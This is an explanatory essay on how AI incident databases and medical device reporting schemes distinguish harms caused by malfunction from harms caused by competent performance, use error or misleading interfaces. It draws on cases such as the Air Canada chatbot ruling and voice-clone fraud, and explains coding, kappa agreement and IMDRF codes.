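# Separating capability-driven harms from malfunction-driven harms in AI incident reporting

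## Incident reports and the causes they try to record

An incident report records an event in which a product or system caused or may have caused harm. Aviation authorities and medical device regulators have collected such reports for decades, and since about 2020 several organisations have done the same for artificial intelligence. They do this mainly to prevent similar harms, which requires some idea of why each one happened. With AI, the cause is often hard to identify, partly because a system can do damage either by failing at its task or by performing it well.

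In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada's policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two last-minute flights, applied, and tried for months to get the money back without success. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

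In February 2025, callers posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff targeted some of the country's best-known business people, using an AI-generated imitation of the minister's voice. D'Alessandro (2025), in *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme*, reported for Euronews that the callers wanted about €1 million wired to an account in Hong Kong, supposedly to free Italian journalists held in the Middle East. Massimo Moratti, an oilman and former president of the football club Inter Milan, paid. Investigators later found and blocked nearly €1 million of his money in a Dutch account, according to ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025).

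The chatbot got the policy wrong, while the voice generator, as far as press accounts show, gave its operators what they wanted. Both cases are in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that editors compile mostly from news stories. The chatbot case is *Incident 639*, and the Italian fraud is Incident 927, whose 26 reports include *Report 4645* (2025). Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database's editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". This definition covers both cases because it does not require the system to have failed.

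The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, runs its own monitor, with a more detailed definition that also covers both kinds of event. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms. Each entry includes a short machine-written reason for its label. *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) lists the reason as "malfunction or erroneous output". *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026) lists it as "malicious use", and concerns a woman in Martinez, California, who wired thousands of dollars to scammers after they imitated her daughter's voice.

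This breadth is deliberate, at least at the AI Incident Database (AIID). In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), the database's founder, told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that one early candidate for a name was "accidents, failures, malfunctions". McGregor rejected it because it "Doesn't cover intended harms". AIID's statement of purpose still refers to "unforeseen and often dangerous failures", so readers could understandably mistake the database for a list of malfunctions.

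### Four kinds of cause

A malfunction is a failure to perform as specified, or as the task required. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the other, and people disagree about which should count. Harm from competent performance, by contrast, is harm that follows when a system carries out a task well, whoever chose the task. Fraud is the plainest example, but nobody has to intend the harm. Paeth and colleagues discuss an allegation that YouTube's recommendation algorithm showed election-fraud content disproportionately to users who already doubted the election result. If the allegation is true, the algorithm was arguably carrying out its task of matching videos to viewers.

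A use error is an act or omission by a user that leads to a result the maker did not intend and the user did not expect. The condition about the user's expectations excludes fraud, since the callers in Italy got the result they wanted. A misleading interface is a display, control, label or instruction that leads a reasonable user to a wrong belief or action. This category also includes misleading information elsewhere in the product.

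"Misuse", a common term in this literature, means use outside the purpose the provider intended, with or without malice. It describes what the person did, not how well the system performed. The system may work, as when someone clones a voice against the provider's rules and gets a perfect copy, or it may fail, as when someone asks a customer-service bot for a diagnosis and gets nonsense.

Each cause has its own remedy. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

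| Cause | Example | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A chatbot misstates a refund policy | Better testing before release, then a repair |
| Competent performance | A voice generator produces a convincing clone for a fraudster | Restricted access, or refusal of certain requests |
| Use error | A nurse enters 50 on an infusion pump instead of 5.0 | Training, or a second check before the dose starts |
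| Misleading interface or information | The pump's screen makes the decimal point almost invisible | Redesign of the screen or the instructions |

A remedy for one cause can be useless or harmful when applied to another. If a company responded to the Crosetto fraud by testing and improving its voice generator, it would make impersonations of the minister more convincing. A hospital that retrained its nurses but kept the bad screen could expect more of the same slips.

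The classification also depends on what one counts as part of the system. In the talk, McGregor counts it as a security incident when a provider's hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve. On that view, a cloned voice can result from a working generator and a failed safeguard. A coder who looks only at the generator will record competent performance, while one who looks at the whole service has grounds to record a malfunction too. Both could be right, and the provider would want to know about both, because repairing a filter is a different task from deciding who should have access.

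One event can have several causes. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot's answer was wrong, which looks like a malfunction. An Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words", which points to misleading information. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page that the chatbot's reply linked to, which amounts to blaming the user. The tribunal rejected this argument. It found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

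Even the malfunction is less certain than the OECD's label implies, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt's loss is the same whether the chatbot generated its own sentences or followed a script, but the repair differs. If it generated them, it produced a false refund rule, and the model needs to be tested or replaced. If somebody typed the wrong rule into a script, the software ran as specified and only the text needs correcting.

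Newer cases raise the same difficulty with more at stake. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a suit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to safeguard users who seek health advice. The allegations suggest different causes. Bad advice would be a malfunction on most accounts, whereas missing safeguards are a matter of how the company designed and presented the product. A coder who could record only one cause would have to leave out the other.

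### Who writes the reports

An incident database is an organised collection of incident reports that people can search and count by field. Four matter most here. AIID accepts submissions from anyone, which human editors review and people and software then classify. It held 6,173 reports in May 2026. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to identify events in news articles and summarise them, and it listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards by September 2026. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which describes itself as an independent, open, public-interest initiative, also reviews public submissions for its AIAAIC Repository. MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) is the US Food and Drug Administration's public database of medical device reports.

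In AIID, a "report" is a single news story or other document about an event, and the database groups reports into incidents. The Air Canada case has six reports and the Crosetto case has 26. A count of reports therefore measures press attention as much as harm.

The AI databases and MAUDE differ most in who writes the reports. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, acknowledged that most AIID reports came from popular journalism, and the AI Incident Database advises readers to treat its contents as representative only of "public incidents". The gap between public incidents and all incidents is probably enormous. Americans filed 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams with the FBI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Those complaints outnumber all the reports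 AIID had gathered since its start, on every subject, by more than three to one.

Journalists also seldom have access to the system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1566* (2026) concerns a man in Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to callers using what was purportedly an AI-generated imitation of his brother-in-law. The entry is based on one newspaper story, and under "implicated AI systems" it lists only generic technologies such as voice cloning, not a product. A coder can guess that the generator worked, because the victim paid, but cannot tell whether the provider had safeguards or even whether the voice was synthetic. The Crosetto case, with 26 reports, is better documented, but D'Alessandro still could not establish whether the callers played a recording or altered a voice live.

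MAUDE's reports come from people much closer to the device. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events. Clinicians, patients and carers may report voluntarily, and the FDA invites them to report use errors as well as product problems. The FDA receives more than two million reports each year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. A manufacturer can often examine the device itself, whereas a newspaper reporting on a chatbot cannot examine the system. But the manufacturer also has a stake in the finding, and US rules allow it to file a report while denying that its device caused the event. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that nobody can determine the cause of an event from this reporting system alone, because reports contain inaccuracies and often no one has verified that the device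 was responsible.

Paeth and colleagues make a related point about AI. Saying that a system caused a harm means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it, and sometimes no available evidence can settle that claim. Someone may have deleted the logs, or they may never have existed. Paeth and colleagues think mandatory reporting would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

### Coding, and how to check it

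Coding turns these accounts into data. A coder, who may be a person or a language model, reads a report and assigns it categories from a fixed list. In MAUDE, the people who submit a report choose its codes themselves from the IMDRF codes, a set of terms that device regulators now share internationally. AIID hosts several competing taxonomies. Under one of them, software classified the Air Canada case as "False or misleading information", with AI as the main cause and the intent as "Unintentional". The OECD's monitor classifies the same event as a malfunction. These labels are compatible, but a researcher who searched both databases for malfunctions might find the case in only one.

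Coders who use the same scheme also disagree. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently because the categories overlap and serve different purposes. Paeth and colleagues report that when researchers developed a taxonomy of harms for AIID, repeated work on the definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate variation between annotators.

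The usual way to measure that variation is to give two coders the same reports and compare their answers. Raw agreement, the share of reports on which they match, is easy to compute and easy to misread. Suppose two coders independently sort 100 reports into malfunctions and capability cases (harms from competent performance), with these results:

| | Coder B: malfunction | Coder B: capability | Total |
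|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: malfunction | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| Coder A: capability | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 + 6 = 86 reports, so raw agreement is 86%. But each coder chose "malfunction" 87% of the time. Two people assigning labels at random at that rate would both choose malfunction in 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7% of cases and both choose capability in 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7%, so chance agreement is about 77%.

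Kappa is a measure that corrects for this. It takes the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.860 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so a kappa of 0.38 is much less reassuring than 86% raw agreement. The problem is almost entirely in the rare category, "capability". When one coder chose "malfunction", the other agreed 80 times out of 87, but when one chose "capability", the other agreed only 6 times out of 13. This is hard to see in the raw agreement because nearly all the matches come from the common category. If coder B had marked every report "malfunction" without reading any of them, raw agreement with coder A would have risen to 87%, while kappa would have dropped to zero.

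Kappa depends on how common the categories are. If the coders had agreed on 43 malfunctions and 43 capability cases, and their 14 disagreements had still split evenly, raw agreement would still be 86%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.72. Kappas from databases with different mixes of cases are therefore not directly comparable, and it helps to see the agreement for each category as well. A high kappa also doesn't guarantee that the codes are correct, because two coders who read the same thin news story can easily make the same mistake.

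The coders' disagreement would not be visible in the totals either. Each coder in the example would publish a count of 13 capability cases, which would look like agreement. Yet between them they put 20 different reports in that category, and only six were chosen by both. Someone reading the 13 files to work out how to restrict access to a dangerous capability would see a substantially different set of cases depending on who had done the coding.

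## Tests for whether a system failed

Coders who disagree about whether a system failed are often using different tests. They may count it as a failure if the system departed from its written specification, didn't serve its intended purpose, didn't do what the user asked, or did more harm than a more competent system would have. These tests give the same result in easy cases, so harder cases are more useful for comparing them.

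Suppose a man photographs a mole and a system tells him it is harmless, but it turns out to be a melanoma. A second case is the Crosetto fraud, in which callers cloned a minister's voice. For a third, suppose a video platform wants people to watch for longer, and its recommender achieves this partly by promoting false claims about vaccines. This recommender is invented, but it closely resembles a case in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which describes an audit of Amazon. The auditors found that searches for popular vaccine terms ranked misleading products above accurate ones, and that customers who interacted with misleading products then saw more of them. Hoffmann attributes this to the "regular functioning" of algorithms meant to promote popular and relevant products.

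### Specification

Under the specification test, a system fails when its behavior departs from its makers' written specification. If the specification is detailed, anyone with a copy of it and the system's logs can check whether the system failed.

Even then, one incident may not show whether the system failed. Suppose the mole checker is a dedicated app specified to detect 95% of melanomas. A single miss doesn't breach that specification, which allows for five in every hundred; only a pattern of misses could. If the app examined 60 melanomas, its makers should expect about three misses. An app that met the specification would miss eight or more only about 1% of the time, so eight misses would be good evidence of a breach. But an incident report seldom includes the app's results on other melanomas.

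The voice generator presumably had to produce a natural and recognisable copy, and the recommender had to lengthen viewing sessions. Both did, so both pass unless somebody had also written that the generator must not clone public officials or that the recommender must not promote false medical claims. The same behaviour would then count as a failure, so a provider can keep its failure count low by writing down few requirements.

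The test is weakest for general-purpose models. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act describes such a model as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and nobody can write down the right output for every request it might receive. If the man had shown his mole to a chatbot, a coder looking for a specification would find, at most, some usage rules, general principles and test scores, none of which would settle what the chatbot should have said about the mole. The coder could still call the answer wrong because a pathologist later found cancer, but would then be judging it against medical fact rather than a specification.

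### Intended purpose

A system's purpose is usually easier to find than its specification. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, in a particular setting and under particular conditions. Evidence of that purpose can come from the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials and statements. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. It doesn't define "failure", but these definitions imply that a system fails when someone uses it as the provider intended and it doesn't achieve that purpose.

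The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but that a provider could expect, given "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or the system's interaction with other software, AI or not. The definition can cover both malicious and non-malicious use.

The dedicated mole checker clearly fails this test. For a chatbot, the result depends on its terms of use and advertisements, which are both evidence of what the provider intended. The terms might rule out diagnosis while the advertisements show people asking about their symptoms. If the terms carry more weight, the man misused the chatbot, though this is among the easiest kinds of misuse to foresee.

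Changing a system's paperwork can change its classification even if the software stays the same. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's acceptable-use policy forbids companies from using its assistant, Copilot, to filter job applications. If an employee then used it to screen CVs, the employer would have changed the intended purpose and might become the legal provider of a high-risk system.

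The voice fraud is misuse, and no provider could call it unforeseeable after the FBI received thousands of complaints about AI-related scams in 2025. But classifying it as foreseeable misuse describes the callers' conduct and doesn't establish how the generator performed. The recommender clearly passes the test, because the platform used it for its intended purpose and it achieved that purpose.

A weakness of the intended-purpose test is that the provider decides what the purpose is. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and left the two definitions unchanged. It made intended purpose the test of whether a component has a safety function, and its preamble specifies the purpose "as determined by the provider". But a component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component, whatever the provider intended.

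The same regulation bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material and, whatever their stated purpose, systems whose design, training or capabilities make it "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if they lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban does not extend to voice fraud, but a coder could apply similar reasoning there. If anyone with a short recording of a minister can clone the minister's voice convincingly, the coder would then check what the provider did to prevent that.

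### The user's task

A coder can apply the task test without the provider's documents by asking what the user wanted and whether the system delivered it. Even a short news story often covers both. The man wanted to know whether his mole was dangerous and got the wrong answer, so the system failed, whether it was a dedicated app or a chatbot. The generator succeeded because it produced the minister's voice, as the callers wanted.

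If the generator had refused, though, it would have failed this test, and a coder who relied on the test alone would have recorded a working safeguard as a malfunction.

It isn't clear who the recommender's user is. Hoffmann distinguishes developers, who build a system, from deployers, who put it to use, and users, who interact with it. One company can be both developer and deployer. The platform, as deployer, asked for longer sessions and got them. A viewer who searched for vaccine side effects presumably wanted accurate information and didn't get it. The recommender therefore did the platform's task but failed at the viewer's. An AI agent may also skilfully do something that neither party asked for.

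A user's request can also differ from what the user needs. Suppose the man had asked a chatbot why a mole like his might be harmless, received an accurate list of reasons, and put off seeing a doctor. The chatbot did what he asked, so whether it failed depends on whether the coder judges the answer by his request or by his evident worry.

### The counterfactual

The counterfactual test does without a standard of correct performance. A coder compares what happened with what would have happened if the system had been more competent and everything else had stayed the same. If *H(c)* is the expected harm at competence *c*, the cases divide like this:

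- *H* falls as *c* rises: the harm came from too little competence, and improving the system would help.
- *H* rises as *c* rises: the harm came from competence, and improving the system would make things worse.

Asking whether a better system would have prevented the harm is probably the most useful of the four tests for choosing a remedy, because the answer shows whether improving the system would help. A better mole checker would have caught the melanoma, but a better voice generator would have fooled more people, and a recommender that was better at holding attention would have spread more false claims.

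The difficulty is that competence has more than one component. A voice generator can get better at imitating voices, which increases harm, and better at judging when to refuse, which reduces it. In an invented example, 100 fraudsters ask an old generator for voice clones. It refuses none of them, and 20 of the clones are good enough to fool a victim. Its successor refuses some of the requests, but 80% of the clones it does make are good enough.

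convincing clones = requests × (1 − refusal rate) × success rate

If the successor refuses 70% of the fraudsters, it produces 100 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 24 convincing clones, and the harm goes up. At a 75% refusal rate it produces 20, the same as the old generator, and at 90% it produces 8, so the harm goes down. The successor is more competent than the old generator in each case, so the coder can't answer "would a more competent system have caused more harm?" without specifying how much each ability improves.

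Better judgement also has limits, because a model may lack the information it needs. Hoffmann describes a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in which safeguards that stop models writing phishing emails will probably stop some ordinary emails too, because models don't have the context to recognise malicious intent. A comedian who wants the minister's voice for a sketch and a fraudster who wants it for a phone call could type the same request. A cleverer model could not distinguish between them by the words alone, though the provider could ask for proof of the minister's consent.

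One could therefore treat refusal as the provider's policy and exclude it when judging a system's competence. But the preamble to the EU's 2026 regulation lists refusal training, alongside content filters and usage restrictions, among the technical measures that could prevent banned images. On that view, refusal is part of the product. Coders don't have to choose between these views if the form has separate fields for how well the system performed the task and whether it should have refused, though they will often have to enter "unknown" in the second.

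Recommenders have a similar problem. A system that was better at recognising false medical claims could do less harm, but only if the platform configured it to demote them. The recommender needs a different objective, which better performance on the existing one doesn't supply.

Holding everything else the same is also hard, because people use better systems more. Suppose a mole checker misses 10% of 1,000 melanomas, or 100. An improved version misses only 5%, but three times as many patients with melanoma use it, so total misses rise to 150 even though the risk per use has fallen. Whether people are worse off depends on what the 2,000 new patients would otherwise have done, since some would have seen a dermatologist and others nobody. For a single incident, it is sensible to hold use constant.

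Hoffmann reports that, so far, the risk of harm correlates "only weakly with model capabilities", since many incidents involve simple systems built for one purpose. This is a good reason not to use capability as a general measure of danger, but it doesn't answer the counterfactual question for any particular incident. We would also expect a weak overall correlation if capability reduced some harms and increased others.

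| Test | Missed melanoma | Voice fraud | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | One miss may be within the specification; a chatbot has no full one | Passes, unless the specification required refusal | Passes, unless the specification barred false claims |
| Intended purpose | A dedicated app fails; with a chatbot, possibly misuse | Foreseeable misuse | Passes |
| User's task | Fails | Passes | Passes for the platform, fails for a viewer who wanted the truth |
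| Counterfactual | More skill, less harm | More skill, more harm; better refusal, less | Better at holding attention, more harm; better at demoting falsehoods, less |

### How car safety divides the matter

Car makers faced a version of this problem when they began to sell vehicles that brake and steer by themselves. A car can hit a pedestrian because a part broke, or because every part worked and the car still didn't recognise the pedestrian. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers these two causes in separate standards.

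The older standard is ISO 26262. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits it to hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electrical and electronic systems, including their interactions. Part 3 (2018) excludes "nominal performance", roughly how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. ISO 26262 therefore covers a severed camera cable or a software bug that loses the command to brake.

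ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the relevant standard when a vehicle's cables and code work but low sun hides a pedestrian from its camera. It covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification or the performance wasn't good enough. In the introduction, ISO gives examples such as a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly or that copes badly with varied conditions, and adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

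ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while the car steers and controls its speed. It excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls "feature abuse". An example from the final draft, in GlobalSpec's *Road vehicles*, is a driver who attaches a substitute hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for real hands.

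The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse has no such exclusion. By that definition the Crosetto fraud is foreseeable misuse, but in car safety terms it is closer to feature abuse. A database with a "foreseeable misuse" field would therefore need a rule on whether the field covers deliberate fraud.

ISO acknowledges that the boundary between its two standards is partly a convenience, since functional insufficiencies could be regarded as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already covers. It treats insufficiencies separately because they need different measures and because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. For example, an engineer can guard against a broken cable by adding a second one, but a second identical camera would be dazzled by low sun too. The engineer instead has to improve the sensing, restrict where the function operates or have the system hand control back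 to the driver.

This is a good model for incident databases, which are also meant to help people find remedies, but its terms don't transfer directly. The missed melanoma is a malfunction in the ordinary sense, because the system did not do what its task required. In ISO's terms it is probably a performance insufficiency, since nothing broke. The recommender looks more like a case of insufficient specification, because somebody asked for longer sessions without specifying what should not be sacrificed to get them.

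The division may also be harder to maintain for AI than for cameras and cables. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in one document. ISO has marked ISO 21448 for revision, and a new edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

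### Accidents in which nothing failed

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues more generally that an accident can happen even when no component fails. One of Leveson's teaching examples is about rental cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Customers drove the cars onto a ferry and switched off their engines. The ferry and the devices both worked, but the ferry's movement triggered the devices, so nobody could drive the cars off at port.

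Reliability and safety are different properties. A component is reliable if it keeps meeting its requirements. Safety, Leveson told the trade magazine Control, is "an emergent property that arises when components interact within a larger context". A component can fail without hurting anyone, or meet requirements that are themselves dangerous, so making every component more reliable does not guarantee a safe system.

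In a 2019 talk (slides published by USENIX), Leveson applied this to battery fires on the Boeing 787. One module monitored the battery bay for smoke and controlled the fans and ducts that would vent it outside. A power unit shut down various electronics when battery voltage was low, including the ventilation, so the smoke could not be vented. According to the slides, the software met all its requirements, and "The requirements were unsafe". Even if the burning battery counts as a failed component, that explains the fire but not the loss of ventilation, which needs a separate remedy.

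In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to System-Theoretic Process Analysis, Leveson writes that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components as well as from component failures. The *STPA Primer* calls accidents caused by such interactions "component interaction accidents". In the chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, Leveson adds that changing circumstances can create these accidents in a design that used to be safe. For example, a recommender that did little harm with cookery videos could do a lot, with no change to its code, when a pandemic filled the platform with rumours about vaccines.

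A report is more informative if it records which components met their requirements and which requirement was missing than if it says only that the system failed. It is fair to say that a system as a whole failed whenever people came to harm, but that makes every accident a system failure, so the label cannot separate one cause from another. In the Crosetto fraud, the voice generator, the telephone network and the bank transfer all worked, as far as press accounts show, but nothing between the call and the payment established that the caller was the minister.

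Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* says accident models should "go beyond assigning blame" and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, and this kind of record serves that purpose.

### Whether the system works at all

Leveson warns against assuming that harm implies failure. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst warn against assuming that an AI system on the market works. They argue that scholars, journalists and policymakers often ask whether a deployment is ethical without first asking whether the system functions or brings any benefit.

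The argument is strongest as a claim about which question to ask first. A debate over when a government may use an algorithm to allocate care assumes that the algorithm can allocate care. If it can't, there is no benefit to weigh against the harm, and the debate makes the product seem more credible than it is. Asking first whether the product works also makes ordinary remedies available, such as consumer protection and product liability law, which people can use without agreeing on an ethics of AI.

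Hoffmann gives the example of an algorithm that Arkansas introduced to set hours of home care for people with disabilities. Many of them lost hours although their needs had not changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Despite repeated complaints, neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

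AI systems have become much more capable since 2022, so there is less reason to presume that they generally don't work. Evidence is still needed about how a particular system performs in a particular job. The AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* makes a similar complaint about AI in education, health care, government and other sectors, and calls AI's benefits "overstated and underproven".

The main objection to requiring proof that a system works is that some harms grow as systems improve. A voice generator would meet this requirement, but the fact that it works well would be a reason for concern. Hoffmann reports that incidents involving pornographic content surged as "nudify" apps and pornographic video generators became more widely available. Making the output of these tools more accurate would not help the people depicted.

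Raji and colleagues offer a partial answer by including missing safety features in their taxonomy of failures. By this definition, a voice generator without safeguards doesn't fully function. That is defensible, but it puts the generator in the same broad class as the Arkansas algorithm, even though the generator needs restrictions and the algorithm needed its arithmetic corrected. Anyone who adopts the wide definition also has to use the subcategories to distinguish such cases.

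*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk disclosures that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Following Raji and colleagues, it grouped errors, breakdowns and attacks as "system failures". Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of these failures, but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes.

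That doesn't refute Raji and colleagues. Companies write these filings for investors, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A company can warn that its AI may make mistakes without checking how often it does.

Coders can also make the reverse mistake of recording that a harmful system worked because a news story about it mentions no malfunction. Before the lawsuit in the Arkansas case, the correct entry would have been "not established".

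## How medical device reports are coded

Medical device regulators have a code for cases like this, D15, "Cause Not Established". It is part of a scheme for coding device reports maintained by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. IMDRF (2020) set out the scheme's structure in a document known as N43. In February 2026, IMDRF (2026) published N86, a guide to choosing codes that includes 20 worked examples. The scheme appears to be the most widely implemented of the forum's guidance, according to Emergo by UL, a consultancy. The FDA uses its own code numbers, but each corresponds to a single IMDRF code, according to the FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes*.

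IMDRF expects coders to give each event at least one code from each of seven groups, rather than sort the whole event into one category. The groups cover the device, the person and the investigation. The person can be a user or an operator, because the notes to IMDRF's *Annex A* (2026), the list of device problems, define "patient" to include anyone the incident affected.

Within most groups, the codes run from general to specific. For example, A0908 means an incorrect or imprecise result, and A090804 means a false positive. Coders should choose the most specific term that fits. Because the longer code begins with the shorter one, an analyst can count false positives alone or all incorrect or imprecise results together.

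### One report from first notice to conclusion

One short example in N86 concerns an implanted device that surgeons removed because its battery had run down too soon. The manufacturer later examined the device and found that a faulty capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, had made it draw too much current, which drained the battery.

The table shows that report's codes in each of the seven groups. IMDRF supplies the problem and component codes for the first report, and the component, findings and conclusion codes for the final one. The other entries are inferred from IMDRF's general rules.

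| Group | Question | First report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: device problem | What problem did people observe? | Premature Discharge of Battery (A070504) | Unchanged |
| G: component | Which part was involved, or might have been? | Battery (G02002) | Capacitor (G0201201) |
| E: signs and symptoms | What symptoms or conditions did the person have as a result? | Insufficient Information (E2401) | Unchanged |
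| F: health impact | What were the consequences for the person? | Device Explantation (F1903) | Unchanged |
| B: type of investigation | How did the manufacturer investigate, or how will it? | Type of Investigation Not Yet Determined (B21) | Testing of Actual/Suspected Device (B01) |
| C: findings | What did the investigation find? | Results Pending Completion of Investigation (C21) | Electrical/Electronic Component Problem Identified (C0201) |
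| D: conclusion | What was the root cause? | Conclusion Not Yet Available (D16) | Cause Traced to Component Failure (D02) |

The problem code stays the same although the explanation changed completely, because the scheme's central choice is to record what people observed separately from what an investigation later found to be the cause. IMDRF wanted problem codes to use "observational language" that does not yet give reasons. A coder who blamed a bad battery on the first day would have been wrong, but "premature discharge" remained accurate after the investigation.

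The separation also suits the people who file the reports, because a nurse can usually say that a device stopped but seldom why. Under the FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report*, importers and facilities such as hospitals fill in only the problem, component and two health groups, while manufacturers must fill in all seven groups.

Another advantage is that regulators can look for patterns before anyone knows the cause. If several hospitals reported premature discharge in the same model, a regulator could start asking questions while the manufacturer was still testing the first device.

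The drawback is that a problem code alone does little to show whether the device was at fault. In another example from N86, an implanted defibrillator picked up electrical noise and doctors replaced it. The manufacturer found that the noise came from something other than the device, which had behaved as its settings required. The report still correctly lists "Oversensing" as the device problem, because that is what the doctors observed. Using the A codes to count malfunctions would wrongly include this case.

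Findings and conclusions are harder to distinguish than observations and causes. A finding is a condition the investigators discovered, such as a corroded circuit board, and a conclusion is the root cause they inferred. The FDA makes the distinction less clear in its coding instructions, where it uses the same sentence for both fields and asks manufacturers to choose codes for "the specific findings in the investigation".

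### Missing information and normal function

A manufacturer that knows only the device's name can still file a fully coded report. It would enter A26 for the device problem, B21, C21 and D16 for the investigation, and similar codes for the person and the component. IMDRF has these codes because an empty field could mean either that the information doesn't exist or that the reporter overlooked the question.

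Codes B21, C21 and D16 are temporary and must not appear in a final report. The FDA tells manufacturers that use one to send a follow-up report with a different code once the investigation is complete. A report coded D16 is therefore unfinished, while D15 means that an investigation reached no definite conclusion about the cause.

Reporters also have to update codes when they learn more about the event itself. IMDRF gives the example of a ventilator described only as inoperative, with a message in its log that it could not write to the log. The first report should contain "Data Problem" for the message and A26 for the unexplained failure. When the manufacturer learns that the ventilator had kept restarting without ever starting up properly, it replaces A26 with "Failure to Power Up". The problem code changes because the description of what happened has improved, but finding the cause, such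 as a broken chip, would not be a reason to change it.

Coders must not record normal function as a problem. In one of IMDRF's examples, a device sounds its low-battery alarm and shuts down, although it was charged that morning. The correct codes are "Premature Discharge of Battery" and "Unexpected Shutdown". Adding the code for the alarm system would be wrong because the alarm worked as intended. That code is correct in another example, in which air passes a sensor in a dialysis line and no alarm sounds.

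This rule would also cover the voice generator that refuses to clone a minister's voice. The refusal is equivalent to the alarm, so a coder following the rule would not record it as a malfunction. But the coder has to know what normal function is, which is harder to establish for a general-purpose model than for the alarm on an infusion pump.

### The codes nearest to the four causes

IMDRF did not design its codes around malfunction, competent performance, use error and misleading interfaces, so any match is approximate. Most conclusion codes in the table come from *Annex D 日本語訳*, a translation of the scheme's fifth edition by PMDA, Japan's device regulator. The codes for AI training and foreseeable misuse are newer and appear in N86.

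| Cause | Observed problem (A) | Conclusion (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The specific problem, such as False Negative Result (A090803) or Unexpected Shutdown (A0719) | Component failure (D02), manufacturing (D03), software design (D0108), software coding (D18), AI training or validation (D19) |
| Competent performance | No direct equivalent | Known inherent risk (D12), intentional off-label use (D1103), deliberate damage or misuse (D1107) |
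| Use error | Problem with the use of the device (A23) | Failure to follow instructions (D1101), unintended misuse (D1102), reasonably foreseeable misuse (D1108) |
| Misleading interface or information | Labelling, instructions or training (A21), human-device interface (A22) | Device difficult to operate (D0102), training (D08), labelling (D09) |
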